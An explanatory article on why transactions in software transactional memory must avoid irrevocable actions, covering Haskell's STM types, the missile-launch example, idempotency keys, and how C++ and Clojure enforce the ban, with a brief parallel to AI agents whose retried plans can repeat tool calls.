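# Irrevocable actions in software transactional memory, and what they teach about agents that retry

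## Why must a transaction that can be re-run do nothing irrevocable?

Software transactional memory (STM) lets the threads of a program, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time, share memory. The programmer marks a block of code as a transaction, a group of operations that takes effect as a whole or not at all, and the STM software makes the block behave as if no other thread were active while it ran. To do this, the software sometimes has to discard a run of the block and start it over. Restarting is harmless if the block only reads and writes memory, but it can do great harm if the block sends an email, charges a card or permanently deletes a file, because these actions are irrevocable, meaning the system cannot undo their effects. Designers of STM systems have either banned such actions from transactions or worked out conditions for allowing them. People who build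 AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through outside services, now face a similar difficulty, because an agent may also abandon a plan halfway and begin again.

### Why threads need transactions

Suppose an account holds 100, and one thread withdraws 30 while another deposits 50. Each thread reads the balance, calculates the new one and writes it back. If both read 100, and the depositing thread writes 150 just before the withdrawing thread writes 70, the account ends at 70 and the deposit is lost. Each thread is correct on its own. The error depends on the order in which their steps run, and because that order varies from run to run, such bugs are very hard to find.

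The usual remedy is a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. A thread takes the lock before it touches the balance and releases it afterwards. This works for one account, but it works badly once a programmer builds larger operations out of smaller ones. *Composable Memory Transactions* (Harris, Marlow and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of two hash tables (a common structure for storing and finding items), each with its own correct insert and delete operations. A programmer wants to move an item from one table to the other without any other thread seeing a state in which neither table contains it. Calling delete and then insert does not achieve this, because each operation protects only itself. The tables could let outside code lock a whole table, but then two threads that take the two locks in opposite orders can wait for each other forever.

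Databases had used a better solution, transactions, for decades. The textbook *Transactional Memory* (Harris, Larus and Rajwar, 2010) describes a transaction as a sequence of actions that looks indivisible and instantaneous from outside. Committing a transaction makes its effects permanent, and aborting it discards them. The programmer puts the delete and the insert into one block and leaves the coordination to the system. The computer scientist David Lomet suggested a similar approach for ordinary programs in 1977, and Herlihy and Moss proposed hardware for it in 1993. Interest grew after about 2004, when single processors stopped getting much faster and manufacturers began to put several on one chip.

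### Optimistic execution

An STM system could use a single global lock to run only one transaction at a time. This would be very slow, because transactions that touch different data would still wait for one another. Optimistic execution, a technique from databases, avoids that wait. The system starts each transaction immediately, without locks, and checks at the end whether another thread interfered. Simon Peyton Jones describes the steps in a tutorial on School of Haskell, a site that teaches the programming language Haskell. The withdrawal of 30 can illustrate them.

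When the thread enters the block, the system gives it an empty transaction log, a private record of what the transaction has read and what it will write if it commits. The block reads the balance. The system checks the log first, in case the transaction has already written a new balance. It finds nothing, so it fetches 100 from memory and records that in the log. The block then writes 70 to the log, while the account in memory still holds 100. Meanwhile another thread deposits 50 and commits, which raises the balance in memory to 150.

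When the block ends, the system performs validation, which checks that the values the transaction read are still current. The log has 100 and memory has 150, so validation fails. The system aborts the transaction, opens a fresh log and runs the whole block again, which is called re-execution. This time the block reads 150 and logs 120. If no other thread interferes, validation succeeds and the system commits by copying the logged writes into memory. Validation and commit must form one indivisible step, because otherwise another thread could change the balance between them.

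The second run is safe because everything the first run did stayed in the log. Some STM systems instead write to memory immediately and save the old values so that they can restore them after an abort, as the textbook by Harris and colleagues explains. With either method, an abort can cancel only changes to memory that the system manages, not a sent email or a printed page. The textbook calls communication with things outside the system's control perhaps the most serious challenge in using transactions.

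Re-execution is also invisible to the programmer and has no fixed limit. In their 2005 paper, Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a long transaction may conflict repeatedly with shorter ones, though they thought this unlikely in practice. A transaction can also re-run without a conflict. In Haskell, the function `retry` abandons the transaction and runs it again once another thread has changed something it read. A programmer therefore cannot know how many times a transaction will run before it commits.

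### Two ways to launch a missile by accident

The standard illustration comes from the same 2005 paper, which concludes from it that a transaction must "do nothing irrevocable":

```
atomic { if (n>k) then launch_missiles(); S2 }
```

The word `atomic` marks the block as a transaction, `n` and `k` are variables that other threads can change, and `S2` stands for whatever the block does next. The paper gives no values, so the numbers below are only an illustration.

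Suppose `n` is 7, `k` is 3, and `S2` adds one to a counter `c` that starts at 0. Thread 1 runs the block. It reads 7 and 3, launches the missiles, reads 0 from the counter and logs a new value of 1. Before it can commit, thread 2 adds one to the same counter and commits. Validation then fails because thread 1's log records a read of 0 and memory now holds 1. The system aborts thread 1's transaction and runs it again. Since 7 is still greater than 3, the block launches the missiles a second time, when it should have launched them only once. The conflict that forced the re-run involved only the counter, which the block did not touch until after the first launch.

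The other accident can happen with a single launch. This time `n` starts at 5 and `k` at 10, and thread 2 lowers `n` to 1 and `k` to 3 in one transaction.

| Step | Thread 1 (the missile block) | Thread 2 | `n` and `k` in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reads `n` = 5 | | 5 and 10 |
| 2 | | sets `n` to 1 and `k` to 3, commits | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | reads `k` = 3 | | 1 and 3 |
| 4 | finds 5 > 3, launches the missiles | | 1 and 3 |
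| 5 | fails validation (`n` is 5 in the log, 1 in memory), aborts | | 1 and 3 |
| 6 | runs again, reads 1 and 3, launches nothing, commits | | 1 and 3 |

`n` was never greater than `k` in memory. Thread 1 combined an old `n` with a new `k`, so it acted on a state that never existed. There should have been no launch, but validation caught the error only after it had happened.

*Memory effects in doomed STM transactions*, a bug report against GHC, the main Haskell compiler, demonstrates the problem in a short program with the same structure as the missile example. Three threads repeatedly increase two variables together, always keeping `x` below `y`, and occasionally reset them to 0 and 1. A fourth thread reads `x`, then `y`, and tests whether `x` is greater. According to a comment in the code, the test should always be false. Yet the thread does enter the forbidden branch, presumably when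 a reset falls between its two reads. Instead of launching missiles, the branch requests an enormous amount of memory, and the whole program crashes. Haskell's type system would have rejected an actual launch there, so the damage is limited to the crash. Without the two lines that request the memory and store the result, the program runs as expected, because validation at commit catches the bad run and the system discards it.

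Harris and colleagues had noted a related problem in 2005. If a mixed read produces a negative difference that the program's logic rules out, and the transaction passes it to a function that loops forever on negative numbers, the transaction can hang. Their system therefore validates a transaction whenever the scheduler is about to resume its thread, as well as at the end. Other STM systems go further and guarantee opacity, meaning that even a transaction that will later abort sees only a consistent set of values. Under opacity, thread 1 in the table could not have read 5 and then 3.

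Opacity does not make the launch safe, though. Suppose `n` is 7 and `k` is 3 again. Thread 1 reads both correctly and launches. Before it commits, thread 2 raises `k` to 9 and commits. Thread 1 fails validation, runs again, finds that 7 is less than 9 and launches nothing. The first launch was arguably justified when it happened, but a transaction is supposed to take effect at a single point, and thread 1's point now comes after thread 2's change, when the rule called for no launch. So a mistaken action can come from inconsistent values, or from consistent values that went out of date before the commit.

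### What an idempotency key can repair

An action is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent, unlike turning it up by one degree. Using idempotent actions makes repeats harmless, but such actions can still be irrevocable. Deleting a file a second time changes nothing, yet the first deletion may be impossible to undo.

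Many actions, such as charging a card, are not naturally idempotent. For these, the sender can attach an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request and avoid acting on it again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, a study of agents whose requests fail in ambiguous ways, gives a short proof that this works. Assume that the service acts on each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original outcome. Every copy of the request has the same key, including copies that the network delivers late or twice, so at most one takes effect. If the sender repeats the request until an answer arrives, at least one takes effect, so the action happens exactly once.

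If the missile base had such a service, both runs of the block in the double launch would send the same key, say `salvo-1`. The base would fire on the first request and ignore the second, so the repeated run would not launch an extra salvo.

In the mistaken launch, the first run sends `salvo-1` because it read `n` = 5 and `k` = 3. The base has not received this key before, so it fires. The second run finds that no launch is due and sends nothing. The base therefore has no duplicate to ignore, and it has fired one salvo when it should have fired none. The key identifies a request, but it does not show whether the values behind the request were consistent or current. The only real protection here is to confirm the reads before the action and to keep other threads from changing those values until the action is done.

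The two hazards can also occur together in a single payment. For example, the first run of a block might charge a customer $500 based on outdated figures, and the second run might calculate the correct amount, $300. If the second run reuses the first run's key, a service like the one Li models on the payment company Stripe rejects the request because the key matches but the amount does not, so the wrong charge stands. If the second run uses a new key, both charges go through.

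Even against plain repetition, the protection depends on the key staying the same from one run to the next, which is easy to get wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time interval. A program that restarts and recomputes the key in a later interval would get a different one, and the receiver would treat the repeat as a new request. When Li ran agents against services that accepted a key on every write, every remaining duplicate came from an agent that had omitted the key on its first attempt or changed it on a retry.

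### Agents and their plans

An agent acts through tools, and a tool call is one request by the agent to an outside function or service. Examples include web browsers (DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence) and database queries and calls to other programs' interfaces (*Tools*, 2026, part of Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside systems). Under the standard, a second call is not presumed harmless, since the "idempotent" label is off by default and all the labels are only hints, according to the list on Model Context Protocol's blog (2026). A retryable plan is a sequence of steps that the agent, or the software around it, may abandon and run again. Such a plan can lead to both hazards, because a new run can repeat a call that has already taken effect, and the facts that the agent read can change before it acts on them. Li describes the repetition: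 a request to charge a card times out, the agent cannot tell whether the charge went through, and its second attempt bills the customer twice. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes the mistaken action: a supply-chain agent reads the stock level, reasons for a while and orders a quantity that is no longer right, because another transaction has changed the stock in the meantime. Li argues from distributed systems, and He and Yu mostly from databases, so the parallel with the missile block is an inference from the similarity of the cases.

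## How does Haskell keep input and output out of transactions?

The Haskell compiler rejects a program that tries to launch missiles, or even print a single character, inside a transaction. Haskell already marked every operation that performs input or output. When Harris and colleagues added transactions in 2005, they gave them a different mark and provided no ordinary way to convert between the two, so the compiler doesn't need a list of forbidden functions.

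### Actions as values

Haskell marks side effects with types, which tell the compiler what kind of value each part of a program produces. A function with the type `f :: Int -> Int` takes a whole number and returns a whole number. In his School of Haskell tutorial, Simon Peyton Jones contrasts this with `g :: Int -> IO Int`. Given 42, `f` returns the same number every time and has no other effect, while `g` returns an action. Performing that action may read the keyboard, print something or change a variable before it yields a number, which may differ each time.

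In Haskell, producing an action does not perform it. `putChar 'x'` is a value of type `IO ()`, which a program can store, pass to a function or throw away, and the character appears only if the program performs the action. The `()` means that the action returns no useful result. Peyton Jones uses this separation to write a loop as an ordinary function, which takes a number and an action and returns a longer action that repeats the original. A whole Haskell program is a single `IO` action called `main`, and running the program means performing it.

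Programmers build longer actions by listing shorter ones in a do-block:

```
echo :: IO ()
echo = do
  c <- getChar
  putChar c
```

Here `getChar` has type `IO Char`. The arrow gives its result the name `c`, and the last line prints that character.

### The interface for transactions

Like an `IO` action, a value of type `STM a` is an action that yields a result, but it can do far less. It mostly reads and writes transactional variables, which are memory cells of type `TVar a`. In these types, `a` stands for any type.

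| Operation | Effect |
|---|---|
| `newTVar :: a -> STM (TVar a)` | creates a cell with the given content |
| `readTVar :: TVar a -> STM a` | yields the cell's content |
| `writeTVar :: TVar a -> a -> STM ()` | records new content in the transaction log |
| `retry :: STM a` | abandons the run and waits for a change |
| `orElse :: STM a -> STM a -> STM a` | tries one action, and the other if that one calls `retry` |
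| `atomically :: STM a -> IO a` | turns an `STM` action into an `IO` action that runs it as a transaction |

(The 2005 paper has `atomic` where the present library has `atomically`.) A withdrawal from a bank account then looks like this:

```
withdraw :: TVar Int -> Int -> STM ()
withdraw account amount = do
  balance <- readTVar account
  writeTVar account (balance - amount)
```

`withdraw savings 30` has no effect until some code passes it to `atomically`. A programmer can put it in a do-block with a deposit into another account and pass the whole block to `atomically`, which makes the transfer a single transaction. If `withdraw` already called `atomically`, it would be an `IO` action and nobody could combine it with the deposit in one transaction. Harris and colleagues left their own operations as `STM` actions for this reason. A programmer also can't start one transaction inside another,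 because a call to `atomically` is an `IO` action and a transaction can't contain `IO` actions.

### Why the missile program does not compile

In Haskell the missile block becomes:

```
atomically (do
  n <- readTVar nVar
  k <- readTVar kVar
  if n > k then launchMissiles else return ())
```

`launchMissiles` has type `IO ()` because a launch affects the world outside the program's memory. `atomically` accepts only an `STM` action, so every line of its do-block must be an `STM` action. The two reads have type `STM Int`, so they are allowed. The last line is an `if`, and both of its branches must have the same `STM` type. One branch is `return ()`, which does nothing and yields the empty result. It can be either an `STM` or an `IO` action, so here it can have type `STM ()`. The other branch, `launchMissiles`, has type `IO ()`, so the compiler reports a type error.

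A do-block cannot mix `STM` and `IO` actions because the compiler turns each line into a call to a function that joins an action to whatever comes after it. *Cheng Shao pushed to branch wip/T25365 at Glasgow Haskell Compiler / GHC*, a notice of a change to the compiler's source code, reproduces the joining function for transactions, whose type is `STM a -> (a -> STM b) -> STM b`. This function takes an `STM` action and a function that uses its result to produce another `STM` action, so an `IO` action cannot be used in either position.

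A programmer might try to repair the program by deleting `atomically`. The block can then be an `IO` action, so the launch fits, but now the compiler rejects the reads. Wrapping each read in its own `atomically` does satisfy the compiler:

```
do n <- atomically (readTVar nVar)
   k <- atomically (readTVar kVar)
   if n > k then launchMissiles else return ()
```

This version is wrong, though, because it reads the variables in two separate transactions. Another thread can change both variables between the reads, so the program can again launch on a pair of values that never existed together. The types keep irrevocable actions out of transactions, but they don't ensure that the programmer puts the right operations in the same transaction.

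A function that converts an `IO` action into an `STM` action would fix the original program, but Harris and colleagues state explicitly in the 2008 revision of their paper that the interface has none. By design, the compiler checks only the types and does not analyze whether a conflict could happen. It therefore rejects even the School of Haskell version of the example, in which the variables hold 2 and 1 and no other thread exists, so the transaction would presumably run once and launch once.

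The separation also protects memory from code outside transactions. That code cannot read or write a `TVar`, so every change to one goes through the STM system. Harris and colleagues call this guarantee strong atomicity, meaning that transactions appear indivisible whatever the rest of the program does. Without it, a thread could overwrite a `TVar` halfway through another thread's transaction.

### Why reading is banned as well

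`getChar` only reads a character, but it is an `IO` action, so the compiler keeps it out of transactions. Reading from a keyboard or a network connection is also irrevocable, because it uses up the input. If a transaction could call `getChar`, it might read the `y` a user typed in answer to one question, then abort because it conflicted with another thread over an unrelated variable. Discarding the log would restore the program's memory but would not put the `y` back into the input. When the transaction ran again, it would read the `n` the user typed in answer to the next question.

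Reads that use up nothing, such as checking a clock or an `IORef` (Haskell's ordinary variable for `IO` actions), are a problem because the system can't reliably validate them. It can check a logged `TVar` against memory because every change to a `TVar` goes through a transaction. But any thread can change an `IORef` directly, so a transaction that relied on one could pass validation and commit with an outdated value.

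A transaction can still wait for input, provided it does not consume it. GHC's documentation for its concurrency module includes a function for this purpose, `threadWaitReadSTM`. The simpler of its two versions, which appears in the code that Shao reproduces, creates a `TVar` containing `False` and starts a thread that waits for data in the ordinary way. When data arrives, that thread sets the variable to `True`. The transaction reads the variable and calls `retry` as long as it is `False`. Programs can also pass the data itself through a `TVar`. An ordinary thread reads a line and puts it into the `TVar`, and a transaction takes it from there. If the transaction aborts, the line is still in the `TVar`.

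### The ban in the formal rules

The 2005 paper also defines the language formally, and GHC's user guide page, *Software Transactional Memory*, still refers readers to the papers for what the features mean. The formal definition uses rules that list every step a program can take. These rules come in two sets, and only one includes input and output.

Steps of the program as a whole have the form

$$P;\Theta \xrightarrow{a} Q;\Theta'$$

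where $P$ is the collection of running threads, $\Theta$ is the content of memory, and $Q$ and $\Theta'$ are the same things after the step. The label $a$ records any input or output. A thread that performs `putChar c` takes a step with the label $!c$, and one that performs `getChar` takes a step with the label $?c$. Other steps have an empty label.

Steps inside a transaction have a different form:

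$$M;\Theta,\Delta \Rightarrow N;\Theta',\Delta'$$

$M$ is the code still to run, $N$ is what remains of it after the step, and $\Delta$ records newly created variables. This arrow has no label. The rules cover reading, writing and creating a `TVar`, `orElse`, and ordinary calculation. No rule covers `putChar`, `getChar`, or starting a thread or another transaction.

One rule connects the two sets in the normal case. If the body of a transaction can go from $M$ to `return N` in any number of inner steps, changing memory from $\Theta$ to $\Theta'$, then the whole program can go from `atomic M` to `return N` in one step, with the same change to memory and an empty label. Other threads cannot act between the inner steps because the program as a whole takes only one step. The formal syntax allows `atomic (putChar 'x')`, but no inner step applies to `putChar`, so the body would never reach `return`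 and the thread would be stuck. The type checker rejects the program before it can run.

These formal rules have no transaction log, and every transaction runs exactly once. The real system may run a transaction more than once, so it matches the rules only if nobody can detect the extra runs. Printing even one character during a transaction would reveal them.

### How `retry` and `orElse` depend on the ban

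Even in the many programs where conflicts are fairly rare, output inside a transaction would be unsafe, because `retry` and `orElse` make it normal for a program to discard work a transaction has already done.

School of Haskell gives an example where an account holds 100 and a thread tries to withdraw 101. The transaction reads the balance, finds it too low and calls `retry`. The transaction log lists the variables the transaction has read, so the system can put the thread to sleep until another thread writes to one of them. Three seconds later another thread deposits 1, the system runs the withdrawal again, and it succeeds. The formal rules treat the failed attempt as if it had never happened, because a transaction that ends in `retry` has no outer step, and the program can only proceed by choosing another thread.

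The attempt may have done some work before it called `retry`. Suppose a transfer first deposits 101 into the target account and then makes this kind of withdrawal from the source. By the time the withdrawal calls `retry`, the log contains the deposit, which the system then discards. If the deposit could also email the recipient, they would get an email about money that hadn't arrived, and another each time the source balance changed but was still too low.

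With `orElse`, a program can discard work even if it has only one thread. The action `orElse a b` performs `a`, and if `a` calls `retry`, the system discards everything `a` wrote and performs `b`. For example, a customer can pay from one account if it has enough money and otherwise from another. Harris and colleagues also use `orElse` to convert an operation that waits into one that gives up immediately. The new operation performs the old one and returns `True`, or returns `False` if the old one calls `retry`. The programmer does not need to see the old operation's code or know how far it gets before it has to wait. If the old operation could print a receipt before that point, the programmer would need to know, because the new operation might return `False` after the receipt had been printed.

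The system can drop a discarded branch's writes, but it must keep the branch's reads in the log and validate them with the rest. Harris and colleagues missed this in the original paper and reported it in 2008. Suppose a transaction tries to withdraw 101 from account A, which holds only 100, and so withdraws it from account B instead. If another thread deposits 1 into A before the transaction commits, the decision to use B is out of date and the money should come from A, even though no other thread has touched B.

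### Returning the action instead of performing it

Programs do eventually have to print, pay and launch. Since an action is a value, a transaction can choose one and hand it out as its result, unperformed. The calling code performs it after the commit:

```
join (atomically (do
  n <- readTVar nVar
  k <- readTVar kVar
  if n > k then return launchMissiles
           else return (return ())))
```

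The important change from the rejected program is the word `return` before `launchMissiles`. `return launchMissiles` is an `STM` action that yields the launch as its result without performing it, so its type is `STM (IO ())`. The other branch yields an action that does nothing. `atomically` turns the block into an `IO` action whose result is another `IO` action, and `join` runs the two in order.

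This prevents both accidents that were possible in the original block. If a run fails validation, the system discards its result and its log, so the launch it selected is never performed. Only the run that commits returns an action to the calling code, which performs it once.

Twan (2010), in a mailing-list reply, quotes a packaged version of the idiom by Simon Marlow, one of the paper's authors. Marlow's `atomicallyIO` is `join` applied to `atomically`, and his `afterCommit` is `return` under a more descriptive name. Twan objected that the name would mislead people. A programmer might write `afterCommit (print 1)` in the middle of a transaction and `afterCommit (print 2)` at the end, expecting both to run. The program prints only 2, because each call only returns an action and the transaction returns only the one from its last line. This code type-checks. To run both actions, the programmer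 has to name the earlier one and combine it with the later one by hand. There have been attempts to add a proper list of actions to run at commit, including the *stm-io-hooks* package, but its Stackage page lists it in none of the site's current package collections.

The idiom also allows shared state to change between the commit and the action. `n` was greater than `k` when the transaction committed, but another thread may change them before the launch. Actions from different threads can also run in a different order from the commits. Suppose one thread raises a balance to 120 and a second then raises it to 150, and each returns an action that prints the new balance. The second thread may print first, which would leave 120 as the last balance on the screen even though the balance is 150.

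A harder restriction is that a transaction cannot use the result of an action it returns, because the action runs only after the commit. It cannot, for example, charge a card and record the confirmation number in the same transaction. Two transactions also cannot exchange information while they are running. Harris and colleagues considered an operation in which two threads meet and swap values, and concluded that they could offer it only as an `IO` action. If it worked inside transactions and one transaction had to start over, the other would have to as well, along with any others that had exchanged values with either of them. In *SimonPJ and Tim Harris explain STM*, a mailing-list discussion, one participant accepted the ban on input and output as technically correct but doubted that it would satisfy practitioners, who may need output to be tied atomically to a transaction. Returning the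 action does not provide that tie, because the program can crash after the commit but before the action runs.

### What a crash destroys

Suppose a shop keeps each order's status in a `TVar`. One thread runs a transaction that changes the status from unpaid to paid and returns an action that charges the customer's card $40. After the transaction commits, a second thread reads the new status and sends the customer a confirmation. Then the power fails before the first thread charges the card.

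A database would still have the committed change after a restart, but STM does not. Harris and colleagues describe their system in 2005 as synchronisation without persistence, and in 2008 they add that it is "not intended to survive crashes". The status and the returned action were both held in memory, so both are lost. The customer has a confirmation of a payment that nobody took, and the restarted program has no record that the charge is still due.

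If the order originally came from a file, the restarted program may find it there and process it again. The result in this case is tolerable, because the customer pays once and gets two confirmations. But if the power had failed a moment later, just after the charge request reached the bank, the restarted program would find the same file and the same empty memory, and it would charge the card a second time. It has no surviving record to distinguish the two cases. Databases can keep such a record by storing the pending action on disk in the same transaction as the change of status.

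The gap between the commit and the charge can cause trouble even without a power failure. One Haskell thread can kill another by raising an exception in it. If the exception arrives after the commit but before the charge, the charge never happens, and the rest of the program continues with the order marked as paid. The bank may also refuse the card. By then the system can't abort the committed transaction, so the program needs another transaction to change the order's status back, and other threads may already have acted on the incorrect status.

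### What the types do not control

The types keep out `IO` actions, but they allow any ordinary calculation, including one that runs forever. Harris and colleagues point out that non-termination is "an effect that the type system does not track". Their remark concerns loops caused by inconsistent reads, which their system catches when it validates a transaction before resuming its thread. If the values are consistent and the code loops anyway, the transaction is valid and will run until another thread changes something it has read. Some loops may also escape validation altogether. According to GHC's documentation, a thread can receive an exception only when it allocates memory, and some loops never allocate any. The 2005 system likewise suspended threads only at certain safe points, so it would presumably never validate a transaction stuck in a loop without one.

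The types also cannot rule out starvation. Harris and colleagues guarantee that one transaction can force another to abort only by committing, so some transaction can always finish, and two transactions cannot keep aborting each other forever. But a particular thread may still never finish its transaction. For example, a transaction might take 20 milliseconds to add up 10,000 account balances while other threads make a deposit into one of those accounts every 5 milliseconds. The sum may never commit, even though every deposit does. Harris and colleagues thought starvation unlikely in practice, but said in 2005 and again in 2008 that they could not tell without further experience. Because the ban keeps input and output out of transactions, a starving transaction only wastes time and delays any action it was going to return.

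Exceptions, which a program raises when something goes wrong, let an aborted transaction pass out information it has read, even though the system discards its writes. In an example from the 2005 paper, a transaction reads a string from a variable, replaces it with "Wuggle", and raises an exception containing the old string if that string was shorter than ten characters. The exception undoes the replacement but carries the old string to the code outside, which can print it.

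Harris and colleagues defend letting an exception carry values out of an aborted transaction. Before an exception leaves a transaction, the system validates the log. If validation fails, the exception may have arisen only because the transaction read inconsistent values, so the system discards the exception and runs the transaction again. Any value that gets out therefore belongs to a consistent view of memory. They add that programmers could hardly debug an error if its message contained no information from the transaction. The defence seems sound for the purposes of the ban on input and output, because the code that receives the exception is ordinary `IO` code that runs after the transaction is over and acts on validated values, much like code that performs a returned action. An exception can even contain a `TVar` that the aborted transaction created. The system keeps such variables alive,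 which is why the formal rules track them separately in $\Delta$.

The designers did change how Haskell handles exceptions that a transaction catches itself. Under the 2005 design, if part of a transaction read an item from a channel and then failed, and the transaction caught the exception and continued, the item stayed read. By 2008 the designers found this inconsistent. A careful programmer would have had to write an operation to put the item back, even though the STM system could do that automatically. In the revised design, the system undoes the failed part and keeps whatever came before it. The current library's documentation, Hackage's *Control.Monad.STM*, describes the same behaviour. As with `orElse`, the system can undo the failed part because that part can only have changed the log.

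### `unsafeIOToSTM`

GHC does contain a function that converts an `IO` action into an `STM` action. It is called `unsafeIOToSTM`, the standard STM library does not include it, and its definition in the code that Shao reproduces is one line long:

```
unsafeIOToSTM (IO m) = STM m
```

GHC's `unsafeIOToSTM` turns an `IO` action into an `STM` action by changing only its type. Both types wrap the same kind of function, so only the compiler's type checking prevents a transaction from printing, and nothing prevents it at run time.

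GHC's documentation calls the function "highly dangerous" and gives three warnings. Two concern repeated runs and an inconsistent view of memory, the causes of the missile accidents. The third is that the system may abort a transaction while the `IO` action is still in progress, without running the exception handlers that normally clean up after a failure. Printing to a file, for example, takes a lock so that two threads do not write at once. If the system aborts the transaction while its thread holds the lock, the code that should release it never runs, and any other thread that wants to write to the file waits forever. The documentation therefore warns against using files here at all and says that mistakes will lead to "random deadlocks". In *Inaccurate docs for atomically*, a mailing-list exchange among library developers, one developer reports that `unsafeIOToSTM` appears able to cause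 a deadlock.

The developer of *persistent-stm*, a library that adds permanent storage to Haskell's transactions, addressed this last warning in a forum discussion called *Is unsafeIOToSTM ever safe?*. Any code run this way must still be correct if its thread vanishes at an arbitrary moment. The developer read the implementations of seemingly harmless operations and found that even generating a random number often involves a lock. One workaround is to have a new thread do the work and pass back the result, but starting a thread might briefly take a lock inside GHC. The developer was fairly sure that the library worked with the current compiler but found no documented guarantee that it would keep working. When one participant suggested that the system lets an action finish before deciding whether to abort, another quoted the documentation's warning that it may not.

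A programmer can also get round the types with `unsafePerformIO`, which gives an `IO` action the type of an ordinary calculation. Transactions may contain any calculation, so the compiler accepts it. The Hackage documentation warns that this is dangerous for the same reasons as `unsafeIOToSTM`. It also describes using `unsafePerformIO` on a call to `atomically`. If a transaction evaluates the result, a second transaction starts inside the first. The types would normally prevent this, but here the code compiles and GHC raises an exception only when the program runs.

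## How do languages without Haskell's types enforce the ban?

At the end of their 2005 paper, Harris and colleagues asked how much of their design could move to imperative languages such as C# and Java, where any function may change memory or print. They expected `retry` and `orElse` to carry over, but they were less sure about the ban on irrevocable actions. A function's declaration in these languages gives the types of its arguments and result, and sometimes the exceptions it may raise, but it usually doesn't show whether the function prints.

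The same example applies to every language below. A shop's program calls `place_order`, which calls `update_stock`. That function lowers the stock count and calls `log_line`, which prints "sold". The programmer who puts `place_order` in a transaction may never have read the other two functions, and so may not know that the transaction prints something.

### Checking when the program compiles: C++

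In September 2015 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO's *Technical Specification for C++ Extensions for Transactional Memory* (2015), a trial design outside the C++ standard itself. Boehm, Luchangco and colleagues, in *Proposed API for Reduced TM Support in C++*, summarise it as two new keywords and an extension to the type system. In its notation, the shop looks like this:

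```
int stock = 10;

void log_line()     { std::cout << "sold\n"; }
void update_stock() { stock = stock - 1; log_line(); }
void place_order()  { update_stock(); }

void sell() {
  atomic_noexcept { place_order(); }
}
```

The compiler rejects `sell`. It has access to the bodies of all three functions, so it infers that `log_line` is unsafe because it prints, that `update_stock` is unsafe because it calls `log_line`, and that `place_order` is unsafe in turn.

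If `place_order` is in a separate file, the compiler sees only its declaration, so the programmer has to add `transaction_safe` to it. The compiler checks this promise when it compiles the function's body, so `update_stock` and everything it calls must be safe too. *Transactional Memory Lite Support in C++* (Spear, Boehm and colleagues, 2021), a later proposal to simplify the design, calls this kind of property "viral". The checking also has a gap, because C++ programs can choose at run time which version of a function to call, depending on the object. The programmer can mark such a function as safe, but according to cppreference's *Transactional memory (TM TS)*, a call that reaches a version without the mark has undefined behaviour, meaning that C++ puts no requirement on what the program then does.

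The block has three forms, which differ in what happens when an exception leaves it. With `atomic_noexcept`, the escaping exception is a run-time error. With `atomic_commit`, the changes to memory stay, and with `atomic_cancel`, the system undoes them. `atomic_cancel` could not fully undo a block that printed a line, since the stock would go back to 10 while "sold" stayed on the screen.

For code that has to print, the specification provides synchronized blocks, which behave as if they all shared a single lock. If the programmer replaces `atomic_noexcept` with `synchronized`, `sell` compiles and prints "sold" once. According to cppreference, the implementation may still run these blocks optimistically while their code is safe, but when a block reaches an unsafe call, the implementation may have to stop speculating and hold a real lock until the call is over. From then on the block is in effect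 an irrevocable transaction, which the system guarantees will not abort. In an example on the Chinese version of the page, *事务性内存 (TM TS)*, ten threads each call a function ten times. The function prints a counter, adds one and prints it again, all inside a synchronized block, and the output runs in order from "0 -> 1" to "99 -> 100" without a repeated or broken line. However, other threads may have to wait whenever one of them prints.

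Spear and colleagues wrote in 2021 that compiler writers had not widely implemented the 2015 design and that some people doubted it needed all its features. They proposed a single construct, `atomic do { ... }`, and dropped synchronized blocks, the option of cancelling a block with an exception, and the compile-time guarantee of safety. They decided against requiring compilers to reject unsafe code, partly because a programmer may know that an unsafe line never runs inside a transaction. For example, `log_line` might print only when a debugging switch is on.

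The current text, ISO's *Extensions to C++ for Transactional Memory Version 2* (2026), gives the shop much weaker protection. Calling a library function for input or output inside the block is undefined behaviour, and calling a function whose body isn't available inline is "implementation-defined", so each compiler's makers decide what it does. The result of our print therefore depends on the compiler. Spear and colleagues describe one permissible kind of compiler that rejects any program in which an atomic block could reach an unsupported operation, and another that takes a global lock at the start of every block and lets almost anything run. Their own prototype runs all transactions one at a time once it meets a forbidden instruction, so "sold" would appear once. A programmer who tests only on the prototype could easily conclude that printing is allowed. The 2026 text is also not part of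 the C++ standard, and according to its scope clause, some of it may never be.

The revision shows that a ban needs exceptions. Adding an item to a C++ list may allocate memory, which may require a request to the operating system that an abort doesn't reverse. A strict ban would therefore exclude most of the standard library. Spear and colleagues allow allocation because no correct C++ program can depend on which addresses it gets or on how much memory the process holds. Their prototype frees the new memory if the transaction aborts, and delays the transaction's own requests to free memory until the transaction commits.

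### Checking while the program runs: Clojure

Clojure, a dialect of Lisp that runs on the Java platform, has had transactions in its core library from early on. Shared values live in refs, which only a transaction can change, and `dosync` marks the transaction. The official guide, Clojure's *Refs and Transactions*, advises programmers to avoid input and output there because transactions re-run, and it offers a macro called `io!` to help:

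```
(def stock (ref 10))

(defn log-line []     (io! (println "sold")))
(defn update-stock [] (alter stock dec) (log-line))
(defn place-order []  (update-stock))

(dosync (place-order))
```

According to ClojureDocs, a documentation site, the `io!` macro throws an exception if the current thread is in a transaction and otherwise runs the code inside it normally. Here the exception propagates out of `dosync` and aborts the transaction, so the program prints nothing and the stock stays at 10. The check works however deeply the call is nested, and `log-line` can still be used outside transactions.

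This check works only if a programmer writes `io!`. Clojure's own `println` does not include it, so if the author of `log-line` leaves it out, the program runs without an error and prints "sold" every time the transaction runs. If the transaction aborts twice before it commits, the log shows three sales for one purchase. Haskell instead bans an action inside a transaction unless the action's type allows it. Even when `io!` is present, the check happens only when the program reaches it, so testing can miss a print in a rarely used branch. And if `update-stock` catches all exceptions, it will also catch the exception `io!` throws, and the transaction will commit without its log line.

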